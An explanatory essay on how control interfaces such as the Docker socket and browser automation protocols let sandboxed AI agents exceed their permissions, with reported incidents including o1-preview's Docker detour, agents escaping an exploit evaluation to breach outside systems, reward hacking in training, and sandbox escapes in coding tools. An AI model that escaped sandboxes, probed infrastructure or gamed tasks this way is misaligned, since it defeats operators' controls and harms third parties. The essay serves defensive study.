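# Debugging and automation protocols as escalation routes for AI agents

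## What control interfaces are and why agents change their risks

A control interface is a way for one program to inspect or manage another program, or a whole machine. Debuggers, web browsers, container engines and cloud platforms all have one. Developers and administrators use them to find bugs, run automated tests, and start and stop services. These interfaces are powerful by design, since a debugger has to look inside a program to be useful.

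AI agents are a new kind of user for these interfaces, one the designers did not anticipate. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a shell (the program that runs typed commands), over many steps. Operators usually restrict what an agent can do, for example by letting it edit one project's files but not read passwords or reach the internet. If the agent can connect to a control interface, it may be able to do the forbidden things anyway, often just by using the interface as documented.

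### How an agent acts on a machine

A language model on its own only produces text. It needs a harness to turn that text into action. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) defines a harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself.

Michael Bolin of OpenAI, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer without a tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool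 calls.

The harness is also a natural place to enforce the operator's policy, the rules on what the agent may do. It can check, record or block the agent's requests before they take effect, which is called interception. Many operators add a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, network and programs a process (a running program) can use. They could instead ask a person to approve every step, but people quickly tire of that. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

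The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the application running the model. One server might fetch weather forecasts and another might drive a browser. Anthropic created the standard and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, 2026). The official MCP specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", meaning that a tool may run any program. It also says that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so the people who build the applications must do so.

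Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. So an operator can confine an agent's shell to one folder and, in the same session, connect the agent to a server that can do anything the user can. Anthropic says more generally that a well-trained model doesn't make up for an overly permissive tool.

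### Why these interfaces trust whoever connects

Developers routinely attach a debugger to a running program to pause it at a chosen line, read the values in its memory, and sometimes change a few before letting it continue. Code editors often do this through a debug adapter, a program that translates between the editor and the debugger. Whoever controls the debugger controls the program and can use whatever rights the program has. If the program contains a security check, they can change its result.

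A container engine runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments with their own view of files and network. In Docker, a widely used engine, the containers are managed by a daemon, a background program that carries out requests from other programs, often with higher privileges than theirs. Those programs send their requests through a local connection point called the Docker socket. Docker explains in its documentation that the daemon normally needs root privileges, the rights of the machine's administrator, and that only trusted users should control it. This is because the daemon can share any folder of the host machine with a container, up to the entire file system. The container can then alter those files without restriction, so anyone who controls the daemon comes close to controlling the machine.

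Browsers have similar interfaces. Developer tools and automation software inspect and control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), and Firefox has a counterpart, the Remote Agent. According to Mozilla's *Security aspects of the Remote Agent*, a connected program can simulate clicks and typing, insert scripts into pages, intercept network traffic, and extract cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. The Remote Agent has no authentication, so any program that can connect can use it. As safeguards, somebody has to switch it on when starting the browser, and by default it accepts connections only from the same machine.

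Mozilla left out a password because its engineers assume that an attacker who can already run commands in the user's account can get at the user's secrets anyway, so the browser could do little to stop them. This reasoning holds for the users Mozilla had in mind, such as a developer debugging a browser on their own laptop, who gains no rights they didn't already have.

The Docker daemon used to listen on a network address that only the local machine could reach, but a malicious web page could trick a browser on that machine into sending it requests. Version 0.5.2 switched the daemon to a Unix socket, which lets administrators use ordinary file permissions to control which accounts can access it. This is safer, but the permissions only check the account, so they can't distinguish a developer from an agent running under the developer's account.

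Mozilla assumes that anyone who can run commands can also reach everything the user can reach. That is true of a person at a keyboard but false of an agent in a sandbox, which the operator built so that the agent could run commands without being able to open the user's private files. An interface that treats every local connection as the developer's own gives the agent back the access that the sandbox removed. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a developer of Google's Chrome tools for agents, makes much the same observation about CDP. That protocol also has no authentication and was designed for a trusted client, which an agent may not be.

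The same post gives a good reason not to overreact. A coding agent with full shell access on a laptop can already read the browser's files, so a connection to the browser adds little. Developers accept a comparable risk whenever they install a software package whose scripts run on their machine. This argument seems right for agents with full access, because a control interface can escalate an agent's powers only if the operator withheld some. But Codex and Claude Code both come with sandboxes now, and the tighter the sandbox, the more an agent can gain from an interface outside it.

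### Authority and the confused deputy

People often confuse an agent's permissions with its authority, which is broader. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) defines permission as what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and authority as everything the program can cause to happen, directly or by asking other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read it, though nobody gave him the permission.

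In a hypothetical case, an operator gives a coding agent one project folder on an office computer but bars it from another, Accounts. The computer also runs a backup daemon, which has access to every folder and can restore an old copy of any of them at a local program's request. The agent sends the daemon a request to restore Accounts to last month's version. The operating system checks the daemon's permissions rather than the agent's, so it allows the restore. This erases a month of bookkeeping, though the agent never opened the folder. An auditor who listed the agent's permissions before or after the restore would find no access to Accounts, even though the agent's authority had always included erasing those records through the daemon.

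This is the confused deputy problem, named by Norm Hardy in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The staff let it write to a system folder so that it could store usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records and the company lost them.

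The compiler had authority both from its own right to the system folder and from the rights of the user who ran it. It could not keep the two apart or specify which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but it became dangerous when the staff later gave the compiler an additional right for an unrelated purpose.

Hardy found problems with the obvious fixes. Checking for the billing file's name would not protect the other sensitive files in the folder, and banning writes to the whole folder would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who wants output in a file must then give the compiler a capability for that file, and a user without one cannot use the compiler's instead.

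Control interfaces fit the pattern, except that their dangerous behavior is intended. Nobody at Tymshare wanted the compiler to overwrite the billing records on a user's behalf, whereas a Docker daemon that gives a container access to the whole disk is doing what its designers intended for a trusted caller. The mistake is letting an untrusted caller reach the socket, and it's hard to see how a bug fix in the daemon could correct that.

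### What a working check requires

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. The office computer doesn't meet this requirement because the operating system correctly identifies the daemon but not the agent that started the request.

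"Least privilege" is also ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro point out that it could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two are very different. An operator who restricts an agent's file permissions but leaves a daemon within its reach has achieved least permission but not least authority. Authority is surely the right measure for agents.

The program being checked must also be unable to tamper with the check. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, sets three requirements for any mechanism that validates access: it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.

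Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called on the operating system's supervisor for jobs such as input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check suspended. The supervisor was in effect an extension of the user. Together with its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test exhaustively. Almost the same description applies to a container daemon.

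Asking only what an agent can access today misses access it could gain later. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that determining whether a user could ever open a file also requires checking whether they can change the file's access rules, and whether they can change who may change those rules. An agent that can't disable a check might still be able to edit the settings of the harness that runs it, or attach a debugger to that harness.

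### What goes wrong, and why

When an agent does get hold of a control interface, three outcomes are worth telling apart.

One risk is that the agent uses the interface to switch off a check by changing the program that enforces the operator's rule, or that program's settings. The rule still exists but is no longer enforced. Anderson's requirement that checks be tamper-proof should prevent this.

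Control interfaces also let agents start work in places that aren't monitored. A harness can record every tool call and still miss most of what happens, because a single call may tell a daemon or a browser to start something that runs elsewhere. Good isolation can make this worse. Anthropic ran Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and found that the isolation also kept customers' security software from monitoring the agent. Browser agents have a similar problem, and *When your user is an AI agent* describes their sessions as mostly unobservable.

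In the remaining outcome, a privileged service acts for the agent, as the backup daemon did. Anthropic had a related problem with its list of internet addresses that Cowork could contact. One approved address belonged to Anthropic's own service, and approving it also let Cowork reach the service's other functions, including file uploads to accounts that the user didn't control. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as granting powers to the agent.

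A single action can have several of these effects at once. A container that an agent starts through the Docker socket may run outside the sandbox, go unrecorded by the harness and have the daemon's privileges. Distinguishing the effects still matters because each needs a different fix, whether protecting a check, extending a monitor or narrowing a service's authority.

An agent might send such a request for several reasons. An attacker may cause it through prompt injection, by placing text in a page, file or message that the agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. The agent may also pursue a legitimate task too far and treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around, as OpenAI's o1-preview did in a 2024 security test when it used a Docker interface that the testers had left open by mistake. In other cases, the agent misreads the situation and, for example, restores the wrong folder.

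Anthropic divides the risks slightly differently, into user misuse or carelessness, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. Misbehaviour includes both overreach and error, which the company expects to move in opposite directions as models improve. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, so they are not necessarily safer to deploy.

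The cause also determines how far work on the model itself can help. According to Anthropic's figures from May 2026, prompt injections against its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A separate safeguard in Claude Code caught roughly 83% of overeager actions before they took effect. These defences are useful, but they miss a known share of cases. Limiting what the agent can reach works the same way whatever the cause. For example, a password that never enters the sandbox can't leak out of it. But the operator has to account for everything the agent can reach through other programs. One way to reduce that reach is to use a wrapper, a program that sits between an agent and a control interface and offers only some of the interface's operations.

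## Models that used control interfaces nobody meant to give them

Before releasing o1-preview in September 2024, OpenAI tested how well the model could hack, and one of the tests went wrong. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report released with the model, describes the incident, which is still the simplest example of a model using a control interface that nobody meant to give it.

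### The Docker interface in the o1-preview test

The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player has to get a hidden piece of text, the flag, out of a deliberately vulnerable system. The flag was in a container on another machine, and the model was supposed to find and exploit a flaw in the software running there. A bug in OpenAI's test set-up prevented the container from starting. When the model couldn't connect to it, it treated this as a network problem and scanned the network for its target. Instead it found the Docker daemon's management interface, which a misconfiguration had left reachable, on the machine hosting the tests.

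Through this interface, the model listed the containers on the machine, identified the broken one and briefly tried to find out why it had failed. When it couldn't fix the problem, it had the daemon start an altered copy of the container and got the flag from that copy.

The model could reach the Docker daemon, which accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, so the model didn't have to break into anything. The model couldn't directly read files inside the container, but the daemon could, making this a case of Hardy's confused deputy with a container engine in place of the compiler.

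This didn't take much hacking skill either. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. A version with about the same ability solved none of the university-level challenges and 7.3% of the professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. Using an administrator's tool as documented is much easier than finding a new flaw in a program, so an agent with poor hacking skills can still do a lot with an open control interface.

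OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expects from models, but also saw in it key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals tend to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or access, because these help with almost anything. The model pursued its goal and, when that proved impossible, acquired more resources (access to the Docker host) and used them to reach the goal in a way nobody expected.

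Both readings seem partly right. A human engineer faced with a dead test server might well open Docker and look around, and the model did start by trying to diagnose the fault. But an engineer who couldn't repair the server would normally report that the test was broken. The model instead took the flag in a way that didn't test the intended skill. Still, "power seeking" is a strong term for a single detour to get a flag, and OpenAI reports no other use of the access.

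The consequences were small because OpenAI's test infrastructure did not rely on the container or the virtual machine to confine a model. OpenAI says the infrastructure stayed secure despite the misconfiguration. An operator who relied on the container boundary would have been much worse off, because control of a Docker daemon is close to control of the whole machine. The model was a "pre-mitigation" version, which lacked the additional safety training of the version OpenAI released.

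OpenAI classed the episode as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as its designers intended. OpenAI had seen more reward hacking in the o1 models than in their predecessor, GPT-4o, and attributed the increase partly to better reasoning. Reward hacking typically occurred when a task was underspecified or a bug had made it impossible.

### Probing during training

Two years later OpenAI gathered far more data on this behaviour while investigating a security incident. In July 2026 its agents got out of a security evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, also covers what the company found when it reviewed the training of the models involved. It examined millions of past runs, including the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that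 a model writes out before it acts.

In one training task, which resembled office work, an agent had to publish a post with a specific "updated" time on a locally running social media site. The interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely and discovered that its browser was running with root privileges. It used the browser to give itself root access, then accessed a running process to change the post's time.

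This case is in some ways more troubling than the Docker case, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything and the privileged program was a tool it was supposed to use. Whoever configured the environment meant to give the agent a browser but in effect gave it control of the machine. As with the backup daemon, a list of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed this.

The agent also got a reward for it. OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scores well more likely. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the copy was stored, gained direct access to the program and submitted it as its own work, which also earned a reward.

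OpenAI then measured how often agents probed off-limits infrastructure during part of one training run. This run had contributed to the research model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. Probing became more frequent as training went on, and was especially common when the tools an agent expected, or its internet access, were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the size of its training runs and the instability of its infrastructure make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

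A rising trend in one run can't by itself show that rewards for probing taught the model to probe, though that is the obvious explanation. The model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model would find more openings even if it were no more inclined to look for them.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that were open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulated security scenarios, where another language model faked the result of every tool call. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure, both its developer's and other companies'. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the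 same degree.

This is better evidence than a trend because Anthropic could compare one model before and after. The comparison makes it fairly likely that training on flawed tasks contributed to what OpenAI saw. However, Anthropic's model was trying to escape from a simulation, and the company says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such incidents.

Fixing the tasks is the natural remedy, but there are many. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It put the flagged environments back into use only after repairs, but some flawed ones stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of chains of thought to the training and evaluation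 of its frontier models.

It is also hard to define which workarounds are unacceptable. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. A customer whose usual tool has stopped working will often be pleased if the agent finds another one. To penalise the bad cases in training, somebody has to decide which workarounds are acceptable. That depends on what the operator meant to allow, which the agent may have no way of knowing.

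### Tasks without a solution

The trigger in both the o1-preview test and the social media task was that the agent could not follow its instructions in the intended way. OpenAI's figures from the July incident suggest that this trigger matters a great deal.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. No model has solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), despite many attempts. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had improvised a message board inside a service that supplied them with software packages. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. On average, an unsolved task came up nearly 50 times as often as one of the others.

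Part of this gap may be due to running time. Agents stop once they solve their task, so those still running after many hours mostly have hard or impossible tasks, and they have had longer to stumble on something. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets, some far beyond what its products offer, were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board. So the figures don't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of working on it for a very long time.

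OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the incident. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they also conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat.

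Their investigation found that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Roughly 1,200 joined the main message board, so most agents never did, even with safeguards off. The instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw and said that it would fail if it used any other approach. The agents discussed this rule at length and put a great deal of effort into getting around it, so better wording alone would probably not have stopped them.

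Wijk and colleagues also cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That is higher than OpenAI's 22% of tasks without a correct answer. If the estimate is right, models must have solved some of these targets anyway, presumably by routes the designers had not intended.

The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards work. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims, so the reported rise in probing comes from OpenAI's own analysis. They also had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and found a number of errors in those agents' work.

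In response to cases like these, Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. This check would have caught the fault in the o1-preview test. Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because a claim can turn out to be false and the agent then has to guess what the operator wanted.

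### Anthropic's reviews of its own models

Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI disclosed the July incident. Its results look milder in some respects, but the two companies measured different things.

The closest parallel to the Docker case comes from Anthropic's automated review of its recent internal evaluations. Among the tests that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found none in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though apparently with less effect than in the Docker case, since none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

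The more serious cases occurred in tests that another organisation had built. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not.

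To look for more such cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its security research, training environments and many other evaluations. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about attacks over the internet but much less so about control interfaces, because the first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. An agent that took over a debugger or a container engine on its own machine might not have left such signs.

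One remark in the same assessment suggests such cases exist. Anthropic had earlier seen Claude Mythos Preview use low-level access to running processes to search for users' credentials. Debuggers depend on this kind of access, and a process's memory often holds passwords or keys that its user never meant to share.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported problems in its own tests in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities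 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nine runs in 43 is a high rate, but the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and it had no cyber safeguards. Most of the actions were attempts to deceive people, so they are stronger evidence that the models are willing to exceed their task than that they tend to seize control interfaces.

Anthropic's October review is more relevant to everyday work, since it includes the company's own use of Claude as well as evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups:

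- Claude exploited a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages for it.

The last group resembles the confused deputy problem on a small scale. The operator had limited the fetch tool, and Claude used an outside service that those limits did not cover. Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier security incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

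### How much carries over to ordinary use

Most of this evidence comes from unusual conditions. The testers had turned off safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Many of the tasks told a model to attack something, and some had no honest solution. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. OpenAI calls its incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents.

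After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to test its safeguards by measuring how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The baseline used the light, generic system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) with which OpenAI tests research models. With the harness and system prompt of Codex, the rate could drop to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI also reports a drop of more than 100 times with the harness and prompt of ChatGPT. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, so it seems that telling a model not to do this prevents a fair amount of it.

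That is a large effect, and probably the best reason not to apply the test results directly to products. But OpenAI describes the Codex experiments as preliminary, and a relative figure doesn't give the absolute risk. One hundredth of the baseline would be 3 runs in 1,000 if the baseline were 30% of runs, and 1 in 10,000 if it were 1%. The comparison also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. This matters to a company that builds its own agent on the same model, because it would have to write its own harness and prompt to have either.

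Another defence is to have a second model check risky actions before they happen. Codex offers this as "auto-review" for tool calls that need elevated permissions. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on runs from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Anthropic found that the comparable feature in Claude Code would have blocked two of its three main incidents. Anthropic's new monitors, which read chains of thought after the fact, did worse on the most serious case because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

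Newer models may behave better without any of this. Anthropic recreated a misconfigured security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was roughly 30%, which is still not low. Anthropic is also cautious about the result because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

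Figures from everyday work are scarce. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other agent work, and that it had observed the model taking misaligned actions to complete tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model).

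Even a rate this low can matter, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. If a task took 100 completions and the true rate were right at the limit, about one task in a hundred would include a circumvention. The true rate could be far lower, and most circumventions presumably don't involve debuggers or container engines. Still, a company that runs agents all day should probably expect some circumventions.

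Some of these cases arose during ordinary work, and at least one involved a public model. The agent with the root browser was trying to set the time on a social media post, and Anthropic's October cases came partly from its own staff's use of Claude. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, though OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers for the test.

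The rates from these evaluations are weak evidence about ordinary use, where the true rates could be far lower. But the circumstances that led to the behaviour are common. Passwords expire, servers go down, and users ask for things that their software can't do. A user's machine may also expose more to an agent than a test sandbox would. o1-preview found a Docker interface that was open by mistake, while many developers keep Docker running on their laptops on purpose. Test designers can check that a task is solvable before they give it to an agent, but a user who asks an agent to fix a failing program usually doesn't know whether the agent has enough access to do it.

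## Docker sockets and the sandboxes of coding agents

Coding agents often have a good reason to use the Docker engine on a developer's laptop. An agent that has changed a web application may need a test database to check its work, and the database often runs in a container. Developers of sandboxes for these agents therefore have to decide whether an agent inside the sandbox may use the engine. In July 2026, several of them had to defend or change their decision.

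### What the engine does and who may command it

A container is an ordinary Linux process, or a group of them, with a restricted view of the machine. According to Docker, its engine sets up namespaces when a container starts, which hide the machine's other processes and give the container its own network connections. The engine also sets up control groups, which limit the container's memory and processor time. The weak point here is not the kernel's namespace code, which production systems have relied on since 2008.

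The Docker daemon usually runs as root because setting up containers involves mounting file systems and configuring networks, which Linux normally reserves for root. By default, Docker gives the containers themselves a much more limited form of root that can't, for instance, load new code into the kernel, so an intruder who takes over a container still has trouble harming the host.

But whoever starts a container chooses its settings, and can restore the rights that Docker removes by default or share any folder of the host with the container. The restrictions therefore protect the host from the program inside a container, but not from the person or program that controls the engine. Docker's documentation gives the example of a web server that creates containers for its visitors. The server has to check every detail of a request, because a malicious visitor could otherwise make it create any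 container. An agent that reads web pages and strangers' code is in much the same position, since some of its instructions may come from an attacker.

On Linux, the socket normally belongs to root and to a group of accounts named "docker". The audit rule *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, from the security company Tenable, warns that a user could gain elevated privileges just by belonging to this group. Many developers add their account to the group so they can use Docker without typing a password, and their agents get the same access unless a sandbox blocks it.

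### Why the sandbox does not cover the engine

The sandboxes in coding agents usually restrict a process and everything it starts. Anthropic says the limits on Claude Code's shell commands also apply to all their child processes. *Run Modes*, a page in the documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes the same rule for Cursor's macOS sandbox. This design is sensible because an agent could otherwise escape just by starting a second program.

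The Docker engine isn't one of the agent's child processes, though, and was typically running before the agent started. The containers it creates belong to the engine, so a container that the agent requests doesn't inherit the agent's limits. As with the backup daemon, the operating system checks the engine's permissions, not the agent's.

A sandbox of this kind can still block the connection to the socket, but it can do little else that is useful. Once the connection is open, the operating system handles the traffic only as data passing between two programs, so it can't distinguish a request for a test database from one for a container with the whole disk attached.

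Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, write in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that a sandbox has moved the boundary to the daemon's interface if it blocks direct writes but leaves a powerful daemon within reach. The engine's own rules then determine what the agent can do, and by default the engine has almost no rules for a caller that is allowed to connect.

### ai-jail and the cost of a convenient default

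ai-jail is an open-source tool that runs a coding agent inside a sandbox. Its developer, who writes as AkitaOnRails, described it in March 2026 in AkitaOnRails' *ai-jail* (2026). On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a small program that builds isolated environments without needing root. The agent sees only its own processes and can read the system folders but not change them. It gets a fresh temporary folder that disappears at the end of the session. Further layers restrict which files it can open and what it can ask of the kernel.

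The tool also passed several parts of the host into the sandbox automatically, including the Docker socket. Docs.rs' *ai-jail 0.8.0*, the documentation of an early version, lists the socket among the defaults, with read and write access. It was included for convenience, since coding agents often need to start a test database and the automatic connection saved users some configuration.

On 25 July 2026 the user mdindoffer reported this as a sandbox escape. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a security notice from the same day, confirms the report. An agent inside the sandbox could have the Docker daemon read any file on the host as root. The other layers didn't prevent this because they restricted the agent, not the daemon. The agent didn't need to exploit a bug in Docker, Linux or bubblewrap.

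The developer released ai-jail 1.16.0 within hours. It keeps the socket out of the sandbox unless the user asks for it, and then warns at launch that this amounts to giving the agent root on the host. Two stricter modes were unaffected because they had never passed the socket in.

AkitaOnRails had known about the danger and had described it in the tool's documentation, which said that the default favoured usability. The notice calls this a design mistake and concludes that something so dangerous, switched on by default, is a vulnerability. That seems right, because people install a sandbox so that they don't have to study every way an agent could reach their files, and a line in the documentation protects only those who read it and understand what it implies.

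The new default doesn't make Docker any safer for people who turn it on. AkitaOnRails needs it in a few projects and advises others to enable it only where they would trust the agent with unrestricted administrator rights. mdindoffer also suggested a filtering proxy between the agent and the engine, which the developer is considering for a later version.

Version 1.16.0 also let users switch Docker on in a settings file inside the project folder. But projects often come from strangers, who could include such a file, and the agent itself normally has write access to the project. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to also ask who can change the access rules applies here. According to NewReleases' *github akitaonrails/ai-jail v1.18.0*, a later release treats project files as untrusted. They can make the sandbox stricter but can't grant it new powers, which have to come from the user's global settings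 or from the command that starts the tool.

The sandbox had other openings besides the Docker socket. Docs.rs' *ai-jail 1.16.2* warns that the default connection to the user's display could expose other local sockets on the host. The sandbox also inherited the user's environment variables, which are settings passed between programs that often include passwords and access tokens. Version 1.18.0 made the display, the network and several other connections opt-in. One user's report about Docker seems to have prompted, or at least shortly preceded, this much broader change to the tool's defaults.

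AkitaOnRails also explains why the underlying problem has lasted so long. Docker has offered ways to reduce the engine's power for years:

- Authorization plugins can check each request, but few people set them up.
- User namespaces, which Docker has supported since version 1.10, map root inside a container to an ordinary account outside it. They are off by default because they break some existing images and storage.
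- Rootless mode runs the whole daemon under the user's own account, with some limits on networking and storage.

Red Hat's Podman, a competing engine from 2018, has no central root daemon. Most tutorials and automated build systems still assume the classic Docker set-up, and AkitaOnRails thinks this habit keeps people from switching more than any technical obstacle does.

An agent that gains control of a rootless engine gets the user's rights instead of root's. On a shared server that is a big improvement, because other people's files stay protected. It helps less on a personal laptop, where the login keys, cloud passwords and browser sessions that a sandbox is supposed to protect mostly belong to the user, so the agent can reach them without root. AkitaOnRails accepts this point, and ai-jail now leaves out the sockets of all container engines unless the user asks for them.

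### Three answers to one report

Five days before the ai-jail notice, Cohen and colleagues had published the overview of their research on coding agents, which covers seven findings in four products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, most of the findings involve files that an agent writes and a trusted tool later runs. The Docker finding instead involves the Docker engine, which an agent inside the sandbox of Cursor, Codex or Gemini CLI could reach and use to do things that the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

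The three vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Daniel Vaughan's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (2026), written for Codex users, summarises their responses. Cursor rated the problem as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI classed it as informational, reasoning that an agent can reach the Docker socket only if someone has explicitly given it a network permission. Google's Gemini CLI team documented the behaviour as intended. Pillar's overview marks the finding as fixed, but it cites only Cursor's advisory, GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc.

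#### Cursor

*CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that matches Cursor's problem. According to the entry, the flaw affected Cursor on macOS before version 3.0.0, when the agent ran in the automatic sandbox mode and the user had installed Docker Desktop and a related developer tool. The agent could then read and change the user's home folder and run commands on the host with the user's rights, without an additional permission prompt. GitHub rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10.

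The missing approval prompt is the best argument for treating this as a vulnerability. Cursor tells its users that a sandboxed command can't write outside approved paths, and that the editor will ask for approval when a command runs outside the sandbox. Here an agent could write outside those paths and run commands outside the sandbox without prompting the user. The user hadn't opted into anything beyond having common developer software on the machine.

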